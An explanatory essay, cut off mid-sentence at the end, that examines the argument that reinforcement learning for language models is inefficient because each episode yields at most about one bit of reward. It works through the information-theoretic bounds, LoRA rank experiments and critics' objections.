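# Objections to Judging Reinforcement Learning by Bits of Reward per Episode

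## What is the bit count, and what was concluded from it?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring what it does and making the better-scored behaviour more likely. Since 2024 AI companies have applied them at growing scale to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. This usually follows a much longer stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In pretraining the model gets feedback on every word or part of a word, but in reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, it may write many thousands of words before it receives a single verdict of right or wrong.

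Between September and November 2025, three writers quantified that difference by measuring feedback in bits, the unit of information. The *bit count* is this practice of comparing training methods by how many bits of feedback they deliver per attempt, per unit of text or per unit of computation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used it in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel followed with his own essay, and both concluded that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to teach a model. John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning researcher, used nearly the same arithmetic for a more practical purpose in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), written with colleagues at Thinking Machines, to find out how small a change to the model reinforcement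 learning needs.

### How each method produces an update

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers.

Pretraining uses text that people wrote. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 25% after reading "The capital of France is". The training program calculates which direction to change each parameter to raise that probability, and moves each one slightly that way. It does the same for "capital" after "The", "of" after "The capital", and so on. A document of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand such corrections, each based on the correct next token. The model at the end of this stage is called the *base model*.

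In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and one complete attempt is an *episode*. In a *rollout*, the model generates that attempt by sampling one token at a time from its own probabilities. The resulting sequence is the *trajectory*, which a program scores only after it is complete.

One of the best-documented cases is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from a base model (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The reward came from rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. For each question, the training program subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each attempt's score and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*. Leaving the format rule aside, if 3 of the 16 attempts are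 right, each right attempt has an advantage of about +2.1 and each wrong one about −0.5. Every token in a right attempt then becomes more likely in proportion to that advantage, and every token in a wrong attempt becomes a little less likely, whether or not that token affected the result. If all 16 attempts fail, all the advantages are zero and the question supplies no signal. This type of update rule is called a *policy gradient*.

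Written side by side, with ∇ for the direction of change in the parameters, the two updates look much alike:

- pretraining: the sum over tokens of ∇ log p(token given the earlier tokens), for text that people wrote;
- policy gradient: A × the sum over tokens of ∇ log p(token given the earlier tokens), for text that the model wrote.

A is the advantage, the only term that depends on the score. This is why an episode of 20,000 tokens can seem to contain only one piece of information.

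### Measuring feedback in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. More generally, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, called the event's *surprisal*. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, the "Paris" to which the model assigned a probability of 25% has 2 bits, and an event that was certain has none.

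*Entropy* is the average surprisal of an outcome that is still open. The *pass rate* p is the probability that the current model succeeds at a task in one attempt. A pass has surprisal log₂(1/p) and happens with probability p; a failure has surprisal log₂(1/(1−p)) and happens with probability 1−p. The average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

When the pass rate p is 0.5, a pass and a failure each have a surprisal of 1 bit, so the average surprisal H is 1 bit. As p moves away from 0.5, one outcome becomes more surprising but also rarer, and the average falls. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits but comes once in a hundred attempts, while each failure carries about 0.015 bits, for an average of 0.08 bits. The slope of H is log₂((1−p)/p), which is positive below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it, so H has its only peak at 0.5. "One bit per episode" is therefore the most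 a pass-or-fail score can provide, and a model that nearly always fails or nearly always passes gets much less.

It is easy to confuse how much feedback the model receives, how much storage the resulting change takes up in its parameters, and how much capability the model gains from that change. The 2025 essays are more relevant to some of these quantities than to others.

### How much feedback arrives

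Ord's upper limit for pretraining is about 16 bits per token, the amount needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 (about the size of GPT-4's) with no other information. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and also making good use of the preceding text reduces it to perhaps 3. Ord considers 3 bits per token a fair figure for most of pretraining.

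Ord checks this against the size of GPT-4. By his figures, the model has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match surprised him, and it is probably partly luck. He assumes about 30 bits per parameter, but Thinking Machines cite experiments in which neural networks could store about 2, which would give 0.2 bits per token. They also put the usual prediction loss at around 1 bit per token, a third of Ord's figure. These corrections matter little here, because the figure for reinforcement learning is several orders of magnitude smaller.

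For reinforcement learning, Ord needs the length of an episode, which the large companies seldom publish. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord takes more than 10,000 tokens as typical, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, or 0.0001 bits per token. The rate is far lower for long agent tasks, in which the model works by itself through many steps. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a million of those tokens would be output, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens if the score is pass or fail. These rates are lower than 3 bits per token by factors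 of 30,000 and 3 million, and he expected the gap to grow as companies trained on longer tasks. The million-token figure is the least certain, since it rests on a guess about one model in one set of tests, but an error of ten times either way would not change the conclusion.

Patel breaks the yield into two factors:

bits/FLOP = samples/FLOP × bits/sample.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the unit in which engineers count training computation, and a sample is one graded answer. Long rollouts shrink the samples-per-FLOP term, which is Ord's point. Patel's own contribution concerns bits per sample, and to isolate it he imagines an answer one token long. In supervised learning, where the trainer shows the model the correct answer, he credits a sample with the surprisal of that answer, log₂(1/p). In reinforcement learning the model finds out only whether its guess was right, so he credits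 the sample with H(p). The two formulas give these values:

| Pass rate | Supervised learning, log₂(1/p) | Reinforcement learning, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

On an ordinary axis, the two curves look comparable, and reinforcement learning comes out ahead above a pass rate of one half, though readers of the essay soon challenged that result. Patel thinks the ordinary axis is misleading because he reads the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training computation, as implying that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same number of FLOPs. Getting from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take about as much computation as getting from 1 in 1,000 to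 1 in 100. So he redraws the chart with the pass rate on a logarithmic scale. On that chart, the bits from reinforcement learning stay close to zero across almost the whole range and rise only in a thin strip at the right-hand edge, where the model is already fairly good.

He adds that low pass rates make the updates erratic. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains no success about 85% of the time, and then a rare success causes a large update. He concludes that reinforcement learning becomes productive only once something else, chiefly pretraining, has raised the pass rate well above 1%. He thinks this also explains why reinforcement learning seems mostly to bring out abilities the base model already had.

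### How much storage the feedback needs

Schulman and his colleagues were studying low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to train an existing model further with less compute. LoRA freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and trains an addition to it, so that the new matrix is W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices. The *rank* is the length of their shorter side, so at rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the rank-1 additions have about 3 million parameters in total.

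Thinking Machines counted bits of reward to estimate whether so small an adapter could hold what reinforcement learning teaches. Their run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the rank-1 adapter. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts each, which comes to 5.3 million bits at the same rate. From this they predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek's result, though they did not attempt it.

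They also give the count a more formal footing. *Mutual information* is how many bits observing one thing provides, on average, about another. Treat the episode as a message about an unknown reward function R, the rule that decides which answers pass. The update G from one episode is S × Adv, where S is the summed gradient along the trajectory and Adv is the advantage. The model produced the trajectory from its own probabilities, so, given the training history, S does not depend on R. Only Adv does. Because processing a message cannot add information to it,

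I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv),

and if the advantage can take B different values, H(Adv) is at most log₂ B. With two values the limit is 1 bit, whatever the size of the model or the length of the episode. Schulman and his colleagues are careful about how far this reaches. It is an upper bound, it falls to zero if the starting model never earns a reward, and it may hold only for policy gradients. A method that also trained the model to predict how its environment responds could conceivably extract much more from the same episode.

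Their experiments agreed with the prediction. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy with adapters as small as rank 1 as it did when they trained all 8 billion parameters. On the larger and harder DeepMath set, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned at almost the same pace at every rank they tried. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict every token of chosen example answers, the low-rank adapters kept up for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This contrast is the best evidence in the 2025 essays that the count tracks something real, but it is loose evidence. The match at rank 1 shows that 3 million parameters were enough, not that the run delivered 320,000 bits, because any smaller number would have fitted as well.

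Later work suggests that the number of bits stored can be much smaller. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) bounds the useful information in the same way, at k × H(R) bits for a prompt with k attempts, where R is the score itself. It then reduces the trainable part of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on these 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score from a reported 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters reached 83%. The 76% baseline is open to question, since another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K. The gain is clearer on a MATH test, where the model scored 64.6% before training, 74.6% with 13 parameters and 78.2% with full training. The GSM8K run used about 90,000 episodes, so the model received up to 90,000 bits of feedback and stored at most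 208. Those 208 bits act on directions taken from the base model's own weight matrices, so they adjust what the model already has more than they store new knowledge.

Kazakov and Javat (2026) ran an independent check in *Structure Over Scale*, training Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems at eight ranks. Rank 1 scored 79.3% against 77.3% for full fine-tuning, a difference well within the run-to-run variation they report for full fine-tuning, so the central finding held. But accuracy fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256, although Thinking Machines had seen no collapse at rank 128 on the same base model. On a set of logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning 19.1%, in a single run of each. That adapter had 22 million parameters for a run of roughly 80,000 episodes. Too little capacity cannot explain either result, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the collapse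 to how the optimisation unfolds. Spare capacity looks close to necessary for learning, but it is plainly not sufficient.

### How much capability it buys

The conclusion that reinforcement learning is inefficient has the least support here, because none of these counts measures capability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over its training. If each episode gave at most one bit, that gain came from at most 5.3 million bits (the format rule could add a little). On Ord's figures, pretraining a model the size of GPT-4 supplies about 3 × 10¹³ bits, more than five million times as many. Yet reinforcement learning clearly contributed far more than a five-millionth of the finished model's skill at competition mathematics.

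Ord acknowledges the problem and qualifies his argument. The bit count is an upper limit. A model may receive fewer bits than the maximum and may learn less than it receives, so a method with a higher limit does not necessarily produce more learning. Graded scores could raise the limit, in theory to 32 bits for a 32-bit score, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. He grants that the argument may be much weaker than it first appears.

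He does not withdraw it, though, and he has a good reason. Comparing two ceilings proves little, but the size of frontier models gives some idea of how much they actually learn in pretraining. For pretraining to fall below the ceiling on long agent tasks, a model would have to learn less than 1 bit per million tokens of text and end up with less than 1 bit of real information for every 100,000 parameters, which is hard to believe. He reconciles the low count with the evident gains from reinforcement learning by supposing that it teaches deeply but narrowly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separately estimates that training computation must grow 10,000-fold to match what a 100-fold increase in computation at the time of use achieves.

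By the summer of 2026 the tension between the count and the results had become a puzzle in its own right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) comes from a writer who at first accepted Ord's reasoning, and who points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps. With batches the size of R1-Zero's, ten steps amount to about 5,000 episodes. The essay keeps the count and looks for reasons why it should matter less than it seems to. Such reasons, together with those of other critics, come down to five objections:

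1. The arithmetic is loose, because what an episode delivers depends on the pass rate, on how finely the score is graded and on what exactly the model is supposed to be learning about.
2. The model's own trajectories, which in agent tasks include real replies from tools and other programs, carry information that a tally of rewards leaves out.
3. Pretraining has already put the needed behaviour within the model's reach, so that a few bits are enough to select it.
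4. A bit of reward is worth more than a bit of text, because it bears directly on success at the task, while most of what next-token prediction teaches does not.
5. The binding cost is the computing of rollouts, since generating text one token at a time uses hardware far less efficiently than processing text that already exists.

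## How many bits does an episode really deliver?

One bit per episode is an upper limit. Critics have complained that it is too low and that the comparison with pretraining is unfair, mostly in the autumn of 2025, in comments under Patel's essay and Twitter posts about the Thinking Machines article. Many of the complaints are right about the arithmetic, but working through several of them lowers the figure for reinforcement learning.

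### The one-bit bound

Take a mathematics question with one correct answer, S. The checker has S and the model does not. The model writes a trajectory τ, the checker compares its final answer with S, and the reward r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then calculates an update g from τ and r. The mutual information I(g; S) between the update and the answer cannot exceed one bit, for these reasons:

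1. The training program calculates g from τ and r alone, and no calculation can add information about S. So I(g; S) ≤ I(τ, r; S).
2. The right-hand side is the sum of what τ reveals about S and what r then adds: I(τ; S) + I(r; S | τ), where the bar means "given". The model wrote τ without access to S, so I(τ; S) = 0.
3. A verdict cannot reveal more than the uncertainty it removes. So I(r; S | τ) ≤ H(r | τ), the entropy of the verdict for someone who has already read the trajectory.
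4. The verdict has two possible values, so H(r | τ) ≤ 1.

Put together, I(g; S) ≤ H(r | τ) ≤ 1.

This limit also applies to the gradient, a point questioned in the Twitter exchange because the gradient has as many components as the model has parameters. Before the checker runs, the training program could already calculate the update for a pass and the update for a fail, and the verdict only determines which one is used.

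The proof holds for any way of calculating g from τ and r, not only for policy gradients. It depends on I(τ; S) = 0, which holds when the model solves a problem by itself. But an agent that runs code or searches the web also receives text it did not write, and this text can carry information about the task. The proof also treats S as uncertain, although the answer to any particular question is fixed. The bits therefore measure what a learner does not yet know, averaged over the answers that might be right.

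An episode often delivers well under one bit. If the checker gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, an episode can deliver at most 0.53 bits. H(r | τ) can also be smaller than H(p), the entropy that Patel calculated from the pass rate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that attempts often fail for trivial reasons, such as one bad tool call or a missing box around the final answer. The checker would reject an answer without its box whatever S was, so that verdict gives no information about S, even if the model passes half the time.

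### Several attempts at one question

Training runs usually sample several attempts at each question, and it is tempting to count a bit for each. When a question has a single right answer, this overcounts. Suppose K attempts end in M different final answers. At most one of the M answers is right, so the verdicts can form only M + 1 patterns: one for each answer that might be right, and one in which every attempt fails. A variable with M + 1 possible values has at most log₂(M + 1) bits of entropy, and M cannot exceed K, so

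I(g; S) ≤ log₂(M + 1) ≤ log₂(K + 1).

Sixteen attempts at a problem can deliver at most 4.1 bits in total, not 16. The limit falls to 1.6 bits if eight attempts answer 41 and eight answer 42, and to 1 bit if all sixteen agree. Sixteen different answers also deliver very little when the model is only guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and if each were equally likely to be right, sixteen different guesses would deliver 0.18 bits in total, because they would nearly always all be wrong.

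*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which aims to steer training towards its most informative pass rate, treats N attempts as independent and so counts N × H(p) bits. For a group of eight, that gives 8 bits with four passes and 4.3 bits with one pass, while the group bound allows only 3.2 bits in either case. Both calculations are correct, but N × H(p) is the entropy of the verdicts for someone who knows only the pass rate. Much of that uncertainty is about which answers the model wrote, and the training program has access to those answers.

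Grouping attempts also changes which pass rate is best. A single attempt delivers the most bits at a pass rate of one half. A group of sixteen reaches its maximum of 4.1 bits only if all sixteen answers differ and are equally plausible, each with a 1 in 17 chance of being right. The advice to aim for 50% therefore follows from the entropy of a single verdict, not from what a group can reveal about a single answer. This doesn't mean training should use very low pass rates, because real groups seldom meet those conditions and a very low pass rate has drawbacks of its own.

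The totals in the 2025 essays and later work shrink accordingly. The last column of the table assumes that every question has one right answer.

| Run | Questions × attempts | At one bit per attempt | At log₂(K + 1) per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH | 10,000 × 32 | 320,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| R1-Zero | 332,800 × 16 | 5.3 million bits | 1.4 million bits |
| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, 13 parameters | 22,500 × 4 | 90,000 bits | 52,000 bits |

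The bottom row is the run by Morris and colleagues, who used the looser limit of k bits for a prompt with k attempts. Using the tighter limit would strengthen their argument that reinforcement learning needs very little capacity. The tighter limit assumes a single right answer, but in programming, many different programs can pass the same tests. Knowing whether one program passes need not reveal whether another does, so the limit there is again k bits.

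The group bound holds even though the aim of training is to learn which methods work, not the answers to the training questions. A lesson about methods can reach the update only through the verdicts, which still have only M + 1 possible patterns. If one method produced all the 41s and another all the 42s, the verdicts on the sixteen attempts show at most which method worked on this question, if either did.

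### Graded rewards and feedback on every token

Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, argued in the Twitter exchange that the limit of one bit per episode comes from giving a single pass-or-fail score at the end, not from reinforcement learning itself. The proof supports her, because only its last step depends on the reward having two values. A score with L possible levels raises the limit to log₂ L bits, which gives Ord's theoretical 32 bits for a 32-bit score. If the checker gives a separate pass-or-fail mark on each of T tokens, the limit becomes T bits.

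A small example shows how much the form of the feedback matters. Suppose the hidden answer is a sequence of ten fair coin flips, and the model writes down ten guesses:

- With one verdict on the whole sequence, the model passes once in 1,024 attempts and receives on average 0.011 bits.
- With a score for how many guesses were right, it receives about 2.7 bits.
- With a mark on each guess, it learns all ten flips in one attempt, which is 10 bits.

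The task and the guesses are identical in the three cases, but the yield differs by a factor of nearly a thousand. Training programs often discard some of this information. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarises an analysis by Yingru Li of episodes with rewards at many steps. If the program adds the rewards into one advantage for the whole episode, the limit is log₂ B bits. If each step keeps its own advantage, the limit rises to the entropy of the whole sequence of rewards, but the program then has to work out which steps earned which rewards.

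Lu uses B for the batch size, while Thinking Machines uses it for the number of values the advantage can take. With pass-or-fail scores the two are related, since a larger group allows more values. In a group of 16, an advantage can take 31 different values, and log₂ 31 is about 5 bits. But this doesn't mean each attempt delivers 5 bits, because all 16 advantages are computed from the same 16 scores, and adding them up would count the same information many times.

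### Patel's comparison, corrected

Patel measured the information from supervised learning as log₂(1/p), the surprisal of the correct label, and the information from reinforcement learning as H(p). Readers objected that these are different kinds of quantity, since surprisal is the information from one particular outcome, whereas H(p) is an average over the possible outcomes. At a pass rate of 9 in 10, his formulas give reinforcement learning 0.47 bits and supervised learning 0.15. This is impossible, because anyone who sees the correct label can work out whether a guess was right, so the label cannot carry less information than being told whether the guess was right.

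A fair comparison averages both over which answer is correct. One reader gave an example in which a learner assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers. Learning the correct label yields, on average,

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits.

In reinforcement learning the learner first commits to a guess, which it picks with the same probabilities. If it picks the first answer, the verdict has an entropy of H(0.5) = 1 bit. For the second answer the figure is H(0.3) = 0.88, and for the third H(0.2) = 0.72. The average is

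0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.91 bits.

When the guess is right, both learners receive the same surprisal. When the guess j is wrong, the supervised learner finds out which answer i is right, an outcome it had given probability p_i. The other learner finds out only that j is wrong, which had probability 1 − p_j. Since p_i and p_j sum to at most 1, the label is always at least as surprising. The surprisals are equal only when there are two possible answers, because rejecting one then identifies the other.

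This correction removes reinforcement learning's apparent lead at pass rates above one half. Suppose the model gives 90% to one answer and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over a hundred others. On average, the label then yields 1.13 bits and the verdict yields 0.42. For a learner that is only guessing, the gap stays as wide as Patel calculated.

Thinking Machines had written that supervised learning arguably provides a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens. Ahmad Beirami, another researcher in the Twitter exchange, replied that an example's length does not affect how much it reveals about the task, an objection that favours reinforcement learning. If a fraction α of the model's own attempts would pass, an example of a passing attempt carries log₂(1/α) bits about the task. At a pass rate of 1%, that is 6.6 bits, whether the example has a hundred tokens or ten thousand. At one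 bit of surprisal per token, the longer example contains 10,000 bits, but nearly all of them specify which of many acceptable solutions the writer chose.

In Beirami's terms, a worked example at a 1% pass rate provides about 80 times as much information as a pass/fail reward (6.6 bits against 0.08), not thousands of times as much. This figure is right for teaching one task that the model can already do occasionally. It is too low for pretraining, where the text also teaches facts and skills beyond any one task. The 80-fold figure also applies only if the example is already available. If the trainer has to find it by sampling the model and keeping the successes, the average yield per attempt is p × log₂(1/p) bits, which never exceeds 0.53. This yield is always below H(p), the entropy of the pass/fail result, because filtering discards the information in the failures.

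### The choice of axis

Patel put the pass rate on a logarithmic axis on the grounds that each tenfold rise takes about the same amount of computation. Several readers doubted this, since scaling laws describe the loss (the average surprisal of the next token), not the pass rate. One reader added that the error rate does roughly follow a power law, but only when the pass rate is already high. Another cited the rule of thumb that raising the pass rate from 0 to 90% takes about as much computation as raising it from 90% to 99%.

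The critics are right that the scaling laws do not support Patel's axis. For an answer one token long, the loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the pass rate. If the loss follows a power law, each doubling of computation reduces it by the same factor. Raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the loss by a fifth, from 16.6 bits to 13.3. Raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 halves the loss, from 6.6 bits to 3.3, and so takes a much larger multiple of computation. Equal steps on Patel's chart therefore do not represent equal amounts of work.

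The table below shows what share of the chart each range of pass rates takes up as a model improves from 1 in 100,000 to 99%.

| Horizontal axis | Below 10% | 10% to 90% | 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of pass rate (Patel) | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Logarithm of loss | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| Logarithm of error rate | 2% | 48% | 50% |

A verdict carries at least 0.47 bits only in the middle column. That range fills less than a fifth of Patel's chart but nearly half of either alternative, so the "thin strip" in which reinforcement learning works is largely a product of how he drew the chart. The alternatives also expand the region above 90%, where verdicts become predictable again and carry less information, only 0.08 bits at 99%. Ord notes in a footnote to his Oxford Martin AIGI essay that many practical uses need reliability above 99%, and that a model may have to practise tasks it can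 already do to get there.

Nobody in the exchange had evidence on how the pass rate responds to computation in reinforcement learning, so none of the three axes deserves much weight. One critic suggested a more modest version of Patel's claim, that on many hard tasks the pass rate stays very low for most of training. That seems right for a model that starts from scratch, but it is less relevant to a company that chooses its training tasks, since the company can start with tasks the model sometimes solves and add harder ones as the model improves.

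### Successes at long odds

Rishabh Agarwal, a reinforcement-learning researcher, objected that a pass confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights far more than a pass confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right in terms of surprisal, because the first carries log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits and the second carries log₂(10) = 3.3 bits.

A success at odds of one in a million delivers 19.9 bits, which is consistent with the one-bit limit because the limit applies to the average over all attempts, including failures. At those odds, successes contribute 0.000001 × 19.9 = 0.00002 bits per attempt. Each failure was almost certain and carries only 0.0000014 bits. The total is about 0.000021 bits per attempt, or 21 bits for a million attempts. By comparison, ten attempts at odds of one in ten yield 4.7 bits on average. If every question in a run the size of R1-Zero's had odds of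 one in a million, its 5.3 million episodes would contain about five successes.

The usual update also makes little use of the extra surprisal. Under R1-Zero's formula, a single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about +3.9 whether the model's true odds were one in 16 or one in a million, because the formula uses only the pass rate in that group. The gradient is somewhat larger for improbable tokens, but it levels off. With respect to the model's score for the chosen token, it is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, and that factor is 0.9 for a one-in-ten token and nearly 1 for a one-in-a-million token. Agarwal's claim about how much a rare success should change the model is sound, but standard training does not produce that change.

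Usually the rare success never comes. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested this with secret numbers planted in the answers of some training examples. They trained the same small adapter with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, the kind of group-based policy gradient described above for R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never wrote a secret in its own attempts, so the verdicts almost never concerned one.

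Patel originally counted the rarity of successes as a further penalty. He calculated that an untrained model would need about 300,000 guesses to have a 95% chance of hitting the right token at least once. A reader pointed out that H(p) already includes this, since it weights the surprisal of a success by its probability, and Patel corrected the essay. The remaining penalty is that updates are erratic at low pass rates, which the average number of bits does not capture.

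### How much of the text can a model learn from?

The pretraining side of the comparison has its own weakness, which is that much of the surprisal in text is noise. The average surprisal of the next token has two parts:

loss = entropy of the text itself + the model's excess over it.

Better training can reduce only the excess. Patel's example is a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is". Suppose there are eight common colours and the model gives each the correct probability of one in eight. The next word then has a surprisal of 3 bits, but the model's excess is zero. The model can learn Bob's favourite colour from the word, but not how to predict colours in general. As pretraining goes on, less remains to be learned, and a growing share of each update is a response to accidents of this kind. Patel described this as rising variance. One reader objected, plausibly, that the variance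 of the gradient stays about the same while the signal-to-noise ratio changes.

Ord's figure of about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining is also an upper bound. Thinking Machines make a related point about their own figure of 1 bit. The total loss in a first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the data, and a model can predict new text well while storing fewer bits than memorising would take.

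Models can nevertheless store noise. Tan and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each sequence containing exactly 704 bits. With every parameter trainable, a model of 2.2 million parameters stored about 4 bits per parameter. It gained less than 0.25 bits per sequence on random sequences it had not seen, so what it stored did not generalize. In a separate test on three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as GRPO did at the same accuracy. These results are small-scale, but they give a rough idea of how much information a model could retain from pretraining. If GPT-4 also stored 4 bits per parameter, it could have kept at most 0.4 bits per training token, based on Ord's figures for its size and data.

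No one knows what share of the surprisal in text is learnable, but the gap between text and an episode is too wide for the exact share to matter. If only 1% of Ord's 3 bits per token were learnable, 10,000 tokens of text would offer 300 bits. An episode of the same length offers at most 1 bit, or about a quarter of a bit if it is one of sixteen attempts at a question with a single answer. Text would offer as little as 1 bit only if 99.997% of its surprisal were noise.

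## Do the model's own trajectories carry information that the count leaves out?

The bit count includes only an episode's reward, but the training program also uses all of the episode's text when it calculates the update. The model may write 20,000 tokens on a mathematics problem, and in an agent task the text includes replies from other programs. Critics suspect that these tokens hold information that the count leaves out.

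An engineer who has the model's weights, the question, the training code and the seed for the random numbers that picked each token can regenerate the model's whole attempt, if the hardware repeats its calculations exactly. To rebuild the update from that episode, the engineer then needs only what came from outside the model. When a model works on a mathematics problem by itself, that is the verdict on its answer, which is at most one bit.

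### A long vector and one bit

In the Twitter exchange of autumn 2025, the researchers Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether an update that sums contributions from thousands of tokens carries information in proportion to the number of tokens.

The trajectories carry no extra information, at least about the hidden answer. Let v be the sum over tokens of ∇ log p(token given the earlier tokens). If the training program subtracts a fixed baseline b from the score, the update is (1 − b)v after a pass and −bv after a failure. The engineer can calculate v without the checker, so the checker's one bit determines which of the two updates is made, even if v has 8 billion components.

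The average of v leads to the same conclusion. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one whatever the parameters are, so a change that makes some attempts more likely must make others less likely. As a result, v averages exactly zero over the model's own attempts. If the verdicts were random, a plain policy gradient would average out to no change. With a real verdict r, what remains is the covariance between the verdict and v:

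average update = E[r × v] = Cov(r, v).

The trajectories supply directions in which the model could move, and the verdicts determine which of those directions the training takes.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs on a toy task in which a small model has to memorise a random number between 1 and N. A supervised learner sees the number and should need about the same few episodes whatever N is, while a learner that is told only whether its guess was right should need more episodes as N grows. The results matched the prediction. The test favours the bit count because a random number has no structure that a model could have learned beforehand.

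The proof limits the total number of bits, but not how many parts of the model's behaviour can share them. The Hacker News commenter bogtog pictures a rollout as 100 small decisions, each of which training makes slightly more or less likely, so that one episode gives "a hundred 0.01 bit insights across 100 contexts". A small example shows that this is coherent. Suppose an attempt involves 101 independent choices between two options, with no prior knowledge of which option is right, and passes if most choices are right. Getting one choice right raises the chance of passing from 46% to 54%. The verdict gives about 0.0046 bits about each choice, or 0.46 bits when summed over all 101 choices. The rest of the one bit concerns combinations of choices. The difference of 8 percentage points takes about 630 attempts to reach two standard errors, but those attempts provide evidence on all 101 choices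 at once.

So bogtog is right that one verdict can teach many small lessons, and these may generalise well. But the lessons all share the same bit of information, and spreading it this way has a drawback.

### Credit for the wrong tokens

The standard update gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu et al., 2026) describes a training run in which Qwen3-4B-Base answered a geometry problem correctly after opening with a pointless table, broken notation, a run of Korean and the stray word "Daisy". Those tokens got the same advantage as the steps that solved the problem, +2.65, which in a group of eight means that the other seven attempts failed.

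To see whether such errors persist, they had Claude Opus 5.5 mark the local errors in successful attempts by a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, during the first 50 updates of training. It marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. The errors therefore do not go away by themselves, though these counts don't show what share of the tokens they make up.

Lou and colleagues call this "positive-credit contamination", but it may be less serious than that name suggests, because wrong tokens also turn up in failed attempts, where they get blame. Over many attempts, a plain policy gradient credits a choice according to how far the pass rate with that choice is above or below the average pass rate. A choice that lowers the pass rate is therefore discouraged on average, and a harmless one gets no net credit. But a particular slip may occur only once in a run, so that nothing cancels its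 credit. Uniform credit thus mainly adds variance to the gradient.

They also compared two ways of assigning credit in a simulated task. Each attempt was a series of steps, and only a few of the 100,000 possible actions at each step earned a reward. One learner credited each step with the attempt's total reward, and the other credited each step with its own reward. The second learner did better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer attempts, fewer good actions and smaller groups. But it had more feedback, a reward for each step instead of one total, so its lead does not show that the bit count misses anything.

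Their training method is a better test, since it adds no feedback at all. They call it TACO, for tail-aware credit calibration. It reduces the credit of tokens that were improbable by the model's own standards at that point in the text. For each token it calculates a threshold

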